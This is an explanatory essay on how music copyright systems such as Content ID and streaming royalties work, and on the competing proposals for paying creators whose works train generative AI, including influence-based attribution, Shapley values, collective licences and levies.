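# Paying for AI training data: what automated copyright enforcement and royalty systems teach

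## How automated copyright systems find works and divide money

Automated copyright systems detect copyrighted works in use online and send money for that use to rightsholders, the people or companies that legally own or control the copyrights. Often the rightsholder is a company and not the person who made the work. Music has two well-established examples. YouTube's Content ID, launched in 2007, scans uploaded videos for songs and footage that belong to somebody else. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) puts Content ID's payments at over $12 billion as of 2024. Streaming services such as Spotify use a monthly accounting system that divides subscription and advertising money among the owners of the songs people played. MusicRadar's *Spotify is the highest paying retailer globally* puts Spotify's payments at more than $11 billion in 2025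 alone.

Companies train generative AI models on enormous numbers of books, pictures and songs, many of them in copyright, and this has reopened the question of who should get paid for what. Several proposals for paying the creators borrow parts of the copyright and royalty systems used for music, so it helps to know how those systems work and where they fail.

### One song, two copyrights

Suppose a songwriter writes a ballad and signs the rights to a music publisher, and a singer then records it for a record label. There are now two copyrighted works, the composition (the melody and words) and the sound recording. The U.S. Copyright Office's *What Musicians Should Know about Copyright* explains that different parties commonly own and license them. If another singer covers the ballad, the cover is a new recording of the same composition, and the original label has no stake in the new recording.

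The two rights also expire at different times. In the United States and Europe, the composition generally stays in copyright until 70 years after the composer's death. A recording is typically protected for 95 years after publication in the United States but 70 in the European Union, so the same recording can be out of copyright in Germany and still protected in the United States. Any system that pays for the ballad has to know which of its two works somebody used, in which country, and who owns that work there.

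### The ballad in a video

Content ID came out of a legal fight. Google bought YouTube in November 2006 for $1.65 billion in stock, and on 13 March 2007 the media company Viacom sued over clips of its programmes that users had uploaded, eventually counting 63,497 of them. YouTube relied on the "safe harbour" in a 1998 US statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which shields a site from liability for its users' uploads if it meets certain conditions, such as promptly removing infringing material once it knows of it. The Second Circuit's appeals ruling in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc* (2012) tied that condition to knowledge of specific infringing items, so general awareness that users were infringing did not remove a site's protection. The court still sent the case back because a jury could have found that YouTube knew of specific clips. A district judge dismissed the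 suit again in April 2013, and the companies settled the following March, as Managing IP's *Google and Viacom settle long-running copyright dispute over YouTube* reported.

On that reading of the law, owners had to find their own works and send notices, and YouTube had no duty to search for them. YouTube built a search tool anyway, while Viacom was suing it and music labels were threatening to sue. In October 2007 Google released a test version called YouTube Video Identification, which it said went "above and beyond our legal responsibilities". Needle (2007), in *Can Google's Video ID System Secure YouTube?*, also reported a caveat on Google's description page that no technology can tell legal from infringing material unless the owners cooperate. The same day Public Knowledge (2007), an American advocacy group, complained that the tool could restrict lawful uses. European law has since moved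 closer to the labels' position and now requires platforms to use state-of-the-art filtering to avoid liability.

When a label registers a ballad with YouTube, it supplies a reference file, a copy of the recording that the software compares with uploads. It also supplies the title, the ownership details, the countries where it holds the rights, and an instruction for handling matches. The publisher identifies a recording of the ballad and declares that it owns the composition. In YouTube's database, the recording then "embeds" the publisher's share, according to YouTube's *Content ID for music partners*. YouTube does not ask when the copyright expires, so if the ballad enters the public domain, Content ID keeps claiming it until the owner updates the entry or an uploader objects.

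Next the software makes a fingerprint, a compact signature of the sound. It usually starts with a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. If the ballad is played on a phone in a noisy café, most of that chart changes, but its strongest points, called peaks, mostly survive. Comparing peaks is therefore far more reliable than comparing whole spectrograms, as *Contrastive and Transfer Learning for Effective Audio Fingerprinting* (2025) illustrates with a clean fragment and a distorted copy. Fingerprints also have to be small because the software must search millions of them. *Applicability and Generalization of Audio Fingerprinting Methods to Speech* (2026) briefly reviews several methods. The song-recognition service Shazam used pairs of peaks, the electronics firm Philips used energy differences between neighbouring frequency bands, and more recent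 methods use a neural network that learns what to keep.

When somebody uploads a holiday video with a ballad playing in the background, Content ID first compares the soundtrack with the fingerprints of known recordings. If it finds no match, it compares the melody alone. This second test catches a fan singing the ballad at a piano, in which case the publisher has a claim but the label does not.

A match produces a claim, an assertion that the video contains the owner's work. YouTube counted over 99% of the roughly one billion claims made in the second half of 2023 as automatic. YouTube then follows the instruction the owner left earlier. The owner can block the video, track its viewing figures, or monetise it by running advertisements and keeping the revenue, or sometimes sharing it with the uploader. Owners chose to monetise more than 90% of claims in the second half of 2022. They can make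 different choices for different countries, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*. If the label wants to monetise the holiday video and the publisher wants to block it, YouTube applies the stricter policy and the label earns nothing. The uploader can dispute a claim, and YouTube holds the advertising money until the dispute ends.

### The ballad as a stream

Spotify doesn't need to recognise the ballad from its sound, because the label, or a distributor acting for a self-releasing artist, delivered the recording, and the service logs each play. Dividing the money is harder because payments for the two copyrights take separate routes.

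Spotify pays out roughly two-thirds of its music revenue, and about four-fifths of that goes to recordings. It divides the recording money by share of streams rather than paying a fixed price per play, so an artist with 1% of a country's streams brings in 1% of that country's pool. The label receives the money and pays the artist under their contract, whose terms Spotify does not know.

The composition's share usually passes through a collecting society, an organisation that licenses many owners' works together and divides the fees among them. Societies exist because songwriters and the many radio stations, bars and websites that might play their songs cannot all negotiate with one another individually. ASCAP, in the United States, handles only the right to perform compositions in public, while GEMA in Germany and SACEM in France also handle the right to reproduce them. For reproduction by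 American streaming services, a 2018 law led to a single body, the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), which has run a blanket licence since January 2021. Societies typically deduct a fee from royalties before paying them out, but under the 2018 law the streaming services cover the MLC's costs through a separate charge. The MLC says its operating budget is under 4% of the royalties it processes, and that the norm for similar organisations is 10 to 15%.

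The Mechanical Licensing Collective's *How It Works* describes how the collective (the MLC) pays royalties for streamed songs. A publisher joins and registers its songs. Each month, streaming services send the MLC the money they owe and a report of what people played. The MLC matches the reported plays to registered songs, calculates what it owes on each and pays its members. Because it matches written records rather than audio, a misspelt title or a missing co-writer can delay or block payment, even for a song that millions of people have played.

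### Four ways the systems fail

An automated copyright system can make a claim on a use that the claimant has no right to claim (a false positive) or miss a rightful claim (a false negative). A false positive can occur even when the software identifies a work correctly. YouTube describes a news channel that deposited footage containing public-domain NASA pictures of a Mars rover. Content ID recognised the pictures correctly but had no information showing that the news channel did not own them, so it made claims against other channels that had used them, including NASA's own. Arnórsson and colleagues therefore separate matching accuracy, which is whether a claim names the work that was used, from enforcement accuracy, which is whether claims fall on all the uses an owner is entitled to claim and on no others. When they uploaded songs to YouTube as a test, they found the matching largely accurate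 and the enforcement much less so.

Some people deliberately cheat these systems. They may claim works they do not own, shift a song's pitch so that its fingerprint no longer matches, or use bots to stream a track around the clock. Because streaming royalties come from a fixed pool, each undetected fake play reduces the payout for real ones. Spotify withholds royalties on the artificial streams it detects. A company that owes a share of its revenue also has a reason to understate that revenue.

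A streaming service pays royalties for every play, including plays of songs that no one has registered or whose co-writers have never come forward. Royalties that cannot be matched to an owner, or that no owner claims, accumulate in what the music industry calls the black box.

Skewed payouts are harder to call a failure, because they can happen without any error. A pro rata pool can be exact to the cent and still send most of the money to a small number of very popular works. Access rules skew payouts further. According to YouTube's *How Content ID works*, the tool is limited to owners with exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that people frequently upload, so a songwriter with ten songs has to go through an intermediary, typically for a fee or a cut of the revenue. The label or publisher is also paid before the person who made the work. Whether any of this is unfair depends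 on what one thinks the payment is for, and people who want creators paid for AI training disagree about that too.

### What training does with a work

A generative model is essentially a list of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. To train one, a developer copies works into a dataset, cuts them into pieces and runs the pieces through the model. A text model has to predict each word from the words before it. Many image and music models have to restore a sample to which the developer has added noise. Software measures the error in each attempt, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and moves on to a piece of another work. After an enormous number of adjustments, the parameters reflect patterns that run across the whole dataset, such as how a chorus tends to resolve or which chords go with sad words.

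Our ballad may have gone through this process only a handful of times. Training on it adjusted the same parameters as training on millions of other works, so nobody can point to the part of the model that came from the ballad. When a user later asks for a sad piano song, the model computes the result from all its parameters together. Most outputs will contain no identifiable piece of the ballad, although it may have altered all of them very slightly. But models do sometimes memorise works, especially those that appear many times in the dataset, and an output can then include a recognisable passage.

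Fingerprinting could catch the memorised passage but not the rest, because it needs an upload and a reference file to share the same peaks or at least the same tune. Loosening the match would not solve this, because the software would start to flag works that are merely similar. YouTube's engineers already have this problem when they look for disguised copies.

The streaming method is hard to apply to AI training for a different reason. A streaming service can count each time a listener plays a recording. A model is trained before customers use it, and each later request draws on the whole dataset without playing any of the works in it. A developer could easily put a share of its revenue into a pool, but it would have no count of uses by which to divide the pool.

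The training dataset is the only place where a song is still a separate, countable work, and a developer could log each work as it is added. Vázquez (2025), a law professor and former record-company lawyer, argues in *Could AI music be the industry's next Napster moment?* that many developers did not, and that they scraped so much, with so little concern for its sources, that tracing the original creators has become almost impossible. Her argument is stronger for existing datasets than for future ones. She compares AI training with Napster, the file-sharing service that shut down in 2001. Napster let people take songs without paying, but each song remained distinguishable, whereas training makes individual songs invisible.

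There are four main positions on payment for training data. Some people want payment by measured influence, in which developers pay owners according to attribution scores that estimate how much a piece of training data influenced a particular output. Others favour collective licences and levies, under which a collecting society or a fund created by law charges AI companies for whole bodies of work at once and shares out the proceeds. Supporters of source records and negotiated deals want developers to document where their data came from, who owns it and on what terms they may use it, leave out the works of owners who refuse, and bargain with the rest. Many AI companies argue that the law should require no payment, because a model learns from works much as a person learns from reading books.

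## The case for paying creators by their measured influence on AI output

People who want creators paid by measured influence point to music streaming as the example to follow. When more people play a song, its owners earn more, and they keep earning for as long as anyone listens. Most licences for AI training don't work this way. According to *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), developers who license music usually pay a flat fee for a whole catalogue or genre. The fee stays the same however much the AI service grows and however heavily the model relies on the catalogue.

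Growth matters because AI music competes with the musicians whose work trained it. Zhang and colleagues cite annual recurring revenue of $300 million at the music generator Suno, and a report from the streaming service Deezer that AI generated 44% of its newly uploaded tracks. In their economic model, a musician's other income shrinks as the AI improves. A musician who sells training rights once therefore agrees to a price before anyone knows how strong a competitor the AI will become. *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, from the international confederation of collecting societies, CISAC, projects that AI could take up to 24% of music creators' revenue by 2028. CISAC represents the creators who would lose the money, and the law firm Venable warns against treating the figure as a definitive forecast. Venable's *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026) still concludes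 that one-time buyouts "cannot survive as the default future for AI music" and that creators' share of revenue must grow as services grow.

Supporters also want a work to earn a royalty when training on it made the model more likely to produce a given output, whether or not the output sounds like the work.

### From a generated track to a payment

*Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) turns these two ideas into a payment system for AI music called Generative Content ID. Content ID pays for a song used in a video, while Generative Content ID would pay for a song that a model used indirectly to make another song. Suppose a subscriber asks an AI service for a sad piano song and then publishes the result.

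1. The service pools its income from subscriptions, advertising, licences and commissioned music, much as Spotify does.
2. It measures how much people use each generated track, for instance by counting streams or licences. Say the sad piano song accounts for $10 of the money due to owners of the training music.
3. Software gives every training work an attribution score for that song.
4. A payout rule turns the scores into shares. Deng and colleagues consider three rules, all of which pay only the K works with the highest scores. The service can split the money equally among them, in proportion to their scores, or by rank, so that the second work gets half as much as the top one and the third work a third as much. If K is three and the scores are 5, 3 and 2, an equal split pays $3.33 each, a proportional split pays $5, $3 and $2, and a split by rank pays $5.45, $2.73 and $1.82.
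5. The service adds up what each work earned across all generated tracks and pays the rightsholders.

Streaming companies already do something like every step except the scoring, but the payout rule strongly affects who gets the money. Deng and colleagues simulated payments for 500 generated pieces of music from a model trained on 28,000 pieces. When only the top-scoring work for each generated piece got paid, 1% of the training pieces collected 59.6% of the money. When the top 500 shared equally, the best-paid 1% collected 2.6%. The 59.6% is partly an effect of the small simulation, since at most 500 works could be paid under that rule. But the attribution scores were the same in both cases, and they don't determine how many works should get paid. The platform, or whoever bargains with it, would have to choose.

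### Estimating what one work contributed

Deng and colleagues define a work's contribution by a counterfactual, a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Imagine that the developer had trained the same model without the ballad. How much less likely would it be to produce the sad piano song? In symbols:

score(m, g) = f(g; all works) − f(g; all works except m)

Here g is the generated track and m is the training work. f(g; D) is the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on the collection D would produce g from the user's prompt. If leaving out the ballad would halve that probability, the ballad's score is the logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the ballad made no difference, and a negative score means it made the track less likely. When a model generates music note by note, the logarithms for successive notes add up, so the service can score a ten-second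 excerpt by summing its notes' scores.

This definition is clear, but following it literally would mean one new training run for every work, or 28,000 runs for the small model in the simulation. Researchers therefore estimate the result from the model they already have, most often with an influence function. It estimates how the finished model would change if training had given the ballad slightly more weight, and what that change would do to the track:

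influence(m, g) = − ∇f(g) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(m)

∇L(m) is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error on the ballad would change if each parameter moved a little. ∇f(g) is the same kind of list for f(g), the log-probability of the generated track. H, the Hessian, is a table of how the training error curves as each pair of parameters moves, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Multiplying the ballad's gradient by H⁻¹ converts the effect of giving the ballad slightly more weight in training into a shift in parameters. The minus sign appears because training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the error. The result is positive when learning from the ballad made the model more likely to produce the track.

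The trouble is the size of H. The pop model that Deng and colleagues used has 124 million parameters, which is tiny beside commercial systems, and its Hessian would have about 15 quadrillion entries. TRAK, one of the two methods they tested, avoids computing it:

TRAK(m, g) = φ(g) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · φ(m) · q(m)

In this formula, φ(x) is the gradient of f for a piece x, compressed by random projection into a much shorter list of numbers. Random projection roughly preserves how closely two gradients point in the same direction, which is most of what the calculation needs. Φ is a table with the compressed gradient of one training work in each row, and Φᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The product ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian and is small enough to invert. It also gives less weight to patterns that many training works share, so an ordinary chord change earns less than an unusual one.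 The term q(m) is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer on the training work, so a work that the model already predicts almost perfectly gets almost no credit.

TRAK still requires training extra models, because averaging over several makes its scores steadier. Deng and colleagues used 50 models for a classical piano dataset and three for pop. They also tested LoGra, which compresses gradients in a way suited to neural network layers. Scores from both methods agreed moderately with actual retraining, which the researchers took as evidence that royalties of this kind are feasible. The scores also depend on choices the paying company makes. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary further training on authors' books can lower those authors' share.

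These experiments used music written as notes rather than audio, so their influence scores can reflect the composition but not the singer's recording. A model trained on audio learns from both, so a royalty system would need a further step to divide the credit between the publisher and the label.

### Influence and resemblance

A simpler system would pay the creators of the works that an output most resembles. Software can turn each track into a list of numbers describing its sound, then rank the training works by how close their lists are to the new track's. Anyone with the track and the catalogue can do this without access to the model. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) treats the approach as useful for finding reproduced works in the output of any generator, but notes that it cannot by itself establish how a training work influenced an output. The sad piano song may resemble our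 ballad only because both use chords common to thousands of songs. The paper also describes logging the music a system draws on each time it generates a track, which avoids the need for estimates. Such a log covers only the music supplied during generation, not what the model absorbed in training.

Deng and colleagues compared their influence scores with how closely training works resembled the output. The two measures agreed on the few most influential works but agreed poorly on the rest, and some training works that sounded similar to a generated track had strongly negative scores. They also describe "hidden influencers", works with high influence scores that sound little like the output. Retraining the model without such works made it less likely to produce a generated sample than retraining it without randomly chosen works. This test used one sample and five training runs, so it shows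 that hidden influencers can exist, but not how many there are. If there are many, similarity search would leave their owners unpaid.

Courts in copyright cases usually look for access to the original work and substantial similarity to it. A work with only a hidden influence on the output would fail the similarity test almost by definition, so paying its owner goes beyond what the owner could ordinarily claim over the output. Supporters of the scheme therefore have to justify the payment by the work's use in training.

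Influence scores are also harder to check than Content ID claims. A musician who gets a wrong Content ID claim can play the video and hear that the claimed song isn't in it. She can't check an influence score by listening, and calculating one requires the model's parameters and training data, which companies rarely share. Deng and colleagues therefore want regulators to require developers to open their models to this kind of measurement.

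### Two similar catalogues

Influence functions and TRAK approximate the effect of leaving out one work while keeping everything else. This approach, called leave-one-out scoring, can undervalue works that resemble each other. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* that if two owners hold nearly identical data, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both can score near zero even if removing both would severely degrade the model.

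Their alternative uses the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It credits each owner with the average improvement their data makes when it joins every possible combination of the other owners' data:

Shapley(i) = (1/n) × Σ [v(S + i) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here i is the owner, n is the number of owners, and S is any group of owners that leaves out i. Σ sums over all such groups, |S| is the number of owners in the group, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size, so that each group size counts equally. The value v(S) is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a model trained on the group's data would produce the output to the probability that a model trained only on public-domain material would.

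Suppose two catalogues of piano ballads are each worth 60 points to a model on their own but, because they overlap, only 70 together. Removing either one lowers the total by 10 points, so leave-one-out credits each owner with 10. The Shapley value averages a catalogue's contribution over both orders in which the two could be added. Each catalogue adds 60 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so each owner is credited with 35.

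If these two owners were the only ones sharing a fixed pool, each would get half under either method. The difference appears when somebody else has a claim on the same money. Add an unrelated catalogue of drum recordings that contributes 30 points in any combination, and divide $100 in proportion to the credits:

| Catalogue | Leave-one-out credit | Leave-one-out pay | Shapley credit | Shapley pay |
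|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballads A | 10 | $20 | 35 | $35 |
| Ballads B | 10 | $20 | 35 | $35 |
| Drums | 30 | $60 | 30 | $30 |

The drum owner's pay doubles or halves depending on the method, although the model, the music and the listeners are the same. Both methods are reasonable. Leave-one-out measures what the developer would lose if one owner withdrew their works, and a developer who can get ballads from B has little reason to pay much for A's. The Shapley value treats A and B as jointly responsible for what ballads add to the model. Wang and colleagues think it unjust for owners to lose their royalties because someone else has similar works. A buyer would say that prices normally fall when substitutes are available. More accurate software would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what creators deserve.

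Wang and colleagues prefer the Shapley value because it is the only method that satisfies four conditions: owners who contribute equally get equal credit, an owner who contributes nothing gets none, the credits add up to the total, and credits for separate outputs can be added together. To get each owner's Shapley Royalty Share, they count negative values as zero and divide the owner's value by the sum of all owners' values. They admit that this step weakens the justification. The values measure probability and only stand in for revenue, which nobody knows for each combination of owners, and once the credits become fractions, the condition that they add up to the total loses its meaning.

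Wang and colleagues trained an image model on logos and calculated shares of influence for four brands, Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google. When the model produced Coca-Cola and DHL logos, the four shares were nearly equal. They saw this as a good result because no brand got a disproportionate share. But the shares always add up to one, so a service that divided a fixed sum this way would pay all four brands for a DHL logo.

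The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained an image model on works by other painters, then trained it further on different combinations of Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The painter whose style the output matched got the largest share. Four painters make 16 combinations, including the one with none of them, but 20 owners would make more than a million. Wang and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with a handful of large owners, and suggest scoring only a sample of outputs.

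*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) avoids the retraining for image models. It runs the finished model only on prompts that belong to a given group of contributors, such as those with the artists' names. It then fits a simpler model that predicts the value of any group, and calculates Shapley values from those predictions. This shortcut assumes that a model's Van Gogh pictures would look much the same if it had never seen the other painters. It therefore largely leaves out what one artist's work contributes to pictures made under another's name, which is a large part of what supporters of payment by influence want to reward.

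This still leaves open how much the developer should keep. Wang and colleagues suggest including the developer as another player, without whom no combination of data has any value. With only the two ballad catalogues, that rule credits the developer with about 43 of the 70 points and each owner with about 13. The developer would then keep about 62% of the revenue, compared with about a third for Spotify.

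Zhang and colleagues score whole catalogues instead of songs, because a label or artist usually collects for everything they own anyway. Their contract combines both kinds of payment:

payment = F + r × a × R

F is a fixed fee, r is the royalty rate, a is the catalogue's attribution score and R is the platform's revenue for the period. The noisier the scores, the more of the payment should come from the fixed fee. The model also complicates the case for royalties, because a platform that cared only about profit would offer a flat fee and no royalty. Musicians dislike uncertain income, and the platform would have to pay them extra to accept it. Royalties appear in the model only if somebody, perhaps a regulator or an auditor, also wants pay to track contribution.

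Venable answers doubts about measurement by arguing that attribution "need only be fit-for-purpose". Payment systems for music have long relied on samples and proxies, and musicians accept them. That is a fair reply to the complaint that influence scores are noisy, but it works less well against the ballad example. A society that samples radio broadcasts estimates the number of plays, and a larger sample makes the estimate more accurate. With influence, the parties would first have to agree on whether the true figure is 10 or 35.

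### Companies that sell influence scores

Several companies now offer these measurements commercially. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* names three that promise to track influence inside the model: Sureel, Musical AI and Soundverse.

Sureel has gone furthest. On 9 September 2025, the Swedish collecting society Stim said it had signed the world's first licensing agreement with an AI music company, the Stockholm start-up Songfox (Desmarais, 2025). Sureel was to trace Songfox's output back to the original works. Under Stim's *License for AI services*, a developer must use an attribution provider that Stim has approved, and the provider must report which recordings and compositions influenced the generated music and to what extent. A developer who retrains the model needs a new licence. The scheme started with recordings from Stim's subsidiary Cora Music and covers only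 songwriters and publishers whom Stim asked individually and who agreed.

*Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that, according to a patent, Sureel's software learns "static attribution vectors" while the model trains and uses them to help calculate each work's percentage of influence on an output. Developers therefore have to build it in from the start, and the licence cannot help artists collect from Suno or Udio for models that those companies trained without it. The software is proprietary, so a songwriter who receives a percentage has little way of telling whether it is closer to a leave-one-out score or a Shapley value. Not all of the payment depends on influence. Owners divide a licence fee according to the number of their works used, the size of the developer's business and other factors. They also receive a share of revenue,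 but Stim has not specified how large it is.

CISAC describes the attribution that Stim requires as "neutral, third-party" technology. On 10 June 2026 Warner Music Group, one of the three largest music companies, agreed to buy Sureel for an undisclosed price. Warner says Sureel will continue as a standalone platform, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*. Sureel had long argued for independent third-party attribution, according to 陳 (2026), *華納音樂買下Sureel，強化AI時代音樂版權追蹤*, a report for the Taiwanese site iThome. Warner has a direct interest in the scores, because when owners share one pool, a larger share for Warner's songs leaves less for everyone else's. That doesn't mean the scores will favour Warner, and Stim can approve other providers. But with proprietary software, other owners would find it hard to rule out bias.

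In Canada, SOCAN (2026), which represents songwriters and publishers, announced in July that it would work with Musical AI. Musical AI's technology assesses influence on the recording and on the composition separately, just as copyright treats them separately. SOCAN wants all AI use to be opt-in. The project is at an early stage, and SOCAN Magazine's *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators* calls the relationship "exploratory".

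The company Soundverse rejects one-time buyouts and argues that training data that contributes more to an output should earn more, according to AInauten's *How Musicians Can Get Paid for Training AI*, a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article.

None of the three companies or the two societies appears to have announced a royalty based on measured influence. In Stim's *When the value of music is challenged, we must drive development* (May 2026), the society's leaders praised the AI licence and reported distributing 2.7 billion Swedish kronor to rightsholders in 2025, but gave no figure for AI. In July Sureel announced a further partnership, with the distributor Symphonic, which the two companies described as "aiming to unlock additional revenue streams". The music company LANDR was ready to pay sooner with a simpler scheme, which divides the money by each owner's share of the dataset and so does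 not need to measure influence. In mid-2026 LANDR said it would make the first payouts from this opt-in AI licensing programme within the month, according to Sound On Sound's *LANDR expand Fair Trade AI programme*.

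## The case for collective licences and levies

Supporters of collective licences and levies would not use attribution scores. A model learns from works by millions of people, and Vázquez thinks getting a voluntary licence for every scraped work "seems truly impossible". A collecting society or a statute could license all those works at once, charge AI companies a share of their revenue and divide the money by a simple rule.

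The rule for dividing the money need not depend on the model. Suppose a society receives $1 million from an AI company and divides it according to the radio plays and streams it already counts. If our ballad had 0.02% of them last year, its owners get $200. Nobody has to decide whether a ballad catalogue contributed 10 points or 35. But payment then depends on popularity rather than usefulness in training, so an obscure song that influenced the model a great deal earns almost nothing.

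### How the schemes work

Under a voluntary collective licence such as Stim's, a songwriter authorises her society to license her work for AI training, and the society negotiates a price with developers. This kind of licence needs no new law, but it covers only people who have agreed to it. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, an analysis of the European options, cites a 2025 EU Council questionnaire which found that such licensing "remains rare in the EU". Small creators often lack the time or knowledge to join, so the catalogue stays too incomplete to give developers legal certainty. Societies also have a weak bargaining position, because a large AI company can make deals directly with a few big publishers.

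An extended collective licence starts as an agreement between a collecting society and a developer. The law then applies the agreement to owners of similar works who never joined the society, usually on condition that the society already represents many such owners. This gives the developer a nearly complete catalogue. Non-members can claim a share of the payments, but those who object have to withdraw their works themselves.

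Under a compulsory licence, also called a statutory licence, the law permits the use, and owners must be paid but cannot refuse. The MLC's blanket licence for streamed songs is one example, and American cable and satellite companies have similar licences to retransmit television broadcasts. Some European laws use a milder arrangement, mandatory collective management, in which owners can exercise a right only through a collecting society. Wolters Kluwer points out that the society can still turn a developer down.

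A levy is a charge on a product or service. Many European countries add one to the price of devices and blank discs to compensate copyright owners for copies that people make at home. People who buy printers pay it even if they never copy a protected work. The Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão expects an AI levy to have the same flaw, because every developer would pay regardless of how much protected material it trained on. Legislators could set an AI levy as a percentage of revenue or a charge on output. They could also send the proceeds to a cultural fund, in which case no money would have to reach the owner of any particular work.

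| Scheme | Works covered | Can an owner refuse? | Who sets the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary collective licence | Those of owners who agreed | Yes, by staying out | The society and the developer |
| Extended collective licence | Also those of non-members | Usually, by opting out | The society and the developer |
| Compulsory licence | Every work the law names | No | Usually a public body or court |
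| Levy | Depends on the law; it may license nothing | Depends on the law | The legislature or a public body |

### Payment in place of permission

Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, offers the most developed argument for giving up the right to refuse. EU law lets companies copy works for commercial data mining unless the owner has opted out in machine-readable form. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends this rule to companies that train their models elsewhere and offer them in Europe. Senftleben objects to this extension in *Removing Copyright Obstacles to AI Training While Ensuring Author Remuneration* (2025). Owners earn nothing from the copying unless they opt out and a developer then wants a deal, and developers have to find and obey an enormous number of opt-outs.

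Senftleben would let developers train freely and charge them when they offer a finished system to the public. If the fee were due at the training stage, start-ups would have to pay it before they had any customers, and developers would owe it even for projects that never reached the market. He also wants the money to go to authors. Under the present rules, licensing deals mostly involve large rights holders, who may not share the proceeds with authors.

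He had earlier seen more promise in the opt-out. According to *A literature review of "lawful" text and data mining*, he argued that the rule could push owners to record their rights in a shared data infrastructure, which would make cheap, large-scale licensing possible. That infrastructure would still be useful under a levy, because a collecting society needs to know whom to pay.

Any European country that requires payment instead of permission must satisfy the three-step test in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. An exception to authors' rights must apply only in certain special cases, and must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. Wolters Kluwer assesses a compulsory licence for AI training against each condition.

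The "special cases" condition is a problem because almost any work can go into a training dataset. But private copying exceptions also cover huge numbers of works and have survived, so the outcome depends largely on how precisely the law defines the permitted use.

Senftleben assesses normal exploitation for each work individually, and argues that the ballad, as one of millions of songs in a dataset, would earn too little for free training to disturb its market in any important way. The legal argument is good, but it does little for authors, since a payment that small will not support anyone. It also covers only the copying done in training. If the licence also let the model's outputs circulate, they could compete with the ballad itself, but without that permission a developer whose model repeated the lyrics could still be liable, as a Munich court held in a case GEMA brought against OpenAI.

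Senftleben thinks fair payment can make up for the harm a broad exception does to the author's legitimate interests, if owners keep the right to opt out. A compulsory licence removes that right. Wolters Kluwer therefore argues that a licence broad enough to protect developers would probably fail the test, while one narrow enough to pass would leave them exposed.

I would not call the dilemma fatal to every scheme, because the law could combine a levy with an opt-out.

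In 2024, the law professors Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun proposed combining a levy with a right to opt out. Owners who opted out would lose their share of the money, and developers would still have to find and obey the opt-outs.

### What governments and companies have proposed

India has the most sweeping plan. On 8 December 2025 its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published an expert committee's working paper under the slogan "One Nation, One Licence, One Payment". Developers would have the right to train on all lawfully accessed works and would owe the owners statutory royalties, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025) reported that they would pay only once they launched a product commercially,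 which matches the timing in Senftleben's proposal. A government-appointed committee would set the rate. Creators could not opt out, according to Bansal's *DPIIT Committee Proposes Mandatory AI Licensing Model With Royalties And No Opt-Out* (2025).

The committee rejected both the free exception that technology companies favoured and the voluntary licensing that creators favoured (European Commission IP Helpdesk, *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing*, 2025). It also found extended collective licensing unsuitable (AI Spectrum India, *DPIIT Publishes First Part of Working Paper on AI-Copyright Interface*). The public had 30 days to comment. The plan was still a working paper in May 2026, when Scaria criticised it in *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (2026).

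In November 2024, Spain's Ministry of Culture published a draft decree on extended licences. It would have let collecting societies license works for training general-purpose AI models on behalf of both members and non-members, with a right to opt out. Much of the opposition came from groups representing the creators the scheme was meant to pay, and the ministry withdrew the draft in January 2025.

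On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution calling for voluntary collective licensing agreements sector by sector, with support from the EU's intellectual property office. The resolution does not bind the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation. By contrast, *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), a study Parliament had itself published, found that a statutory licence came out best under most of the values tried in its model, with the users of AI bearing most of the cost. The model, built by the economist Christian Peukert, accounted for the costs of opting in and out, how representative the remaining training data would be, and the expense of running a licensing system.

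The French AI company Mistral has proposed a levy under which every company selling AI models in Europe would pay a share of revenue into a central fund for new content and the cultural sector. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in the Financial Times in March 2026 that the opt-out had "proven unworkable in practice" (passage reproduced by The Living Library). *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture* (Torregano, 2026) gave the range as 3 to 5%, but Mistral's head of external affairs told AFP that the company had in mind 1.0 to 1.5%.

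At Mistral's rate, a company with €1 billion in European revenue would pay €10 million to €15 million. Spotify pays out a far larger share of its revenue, although its customers pay for music, while many of Mistral's pay for help with code or office work. Mistral also has something to gain, because Mensch complained that legal uncertainty puts European developers at a disadvantage, and the levy would apply equally to their American rivals. Torregano reported that SACEM cautiously welcomed the levy, while producers called for voluntary licences.

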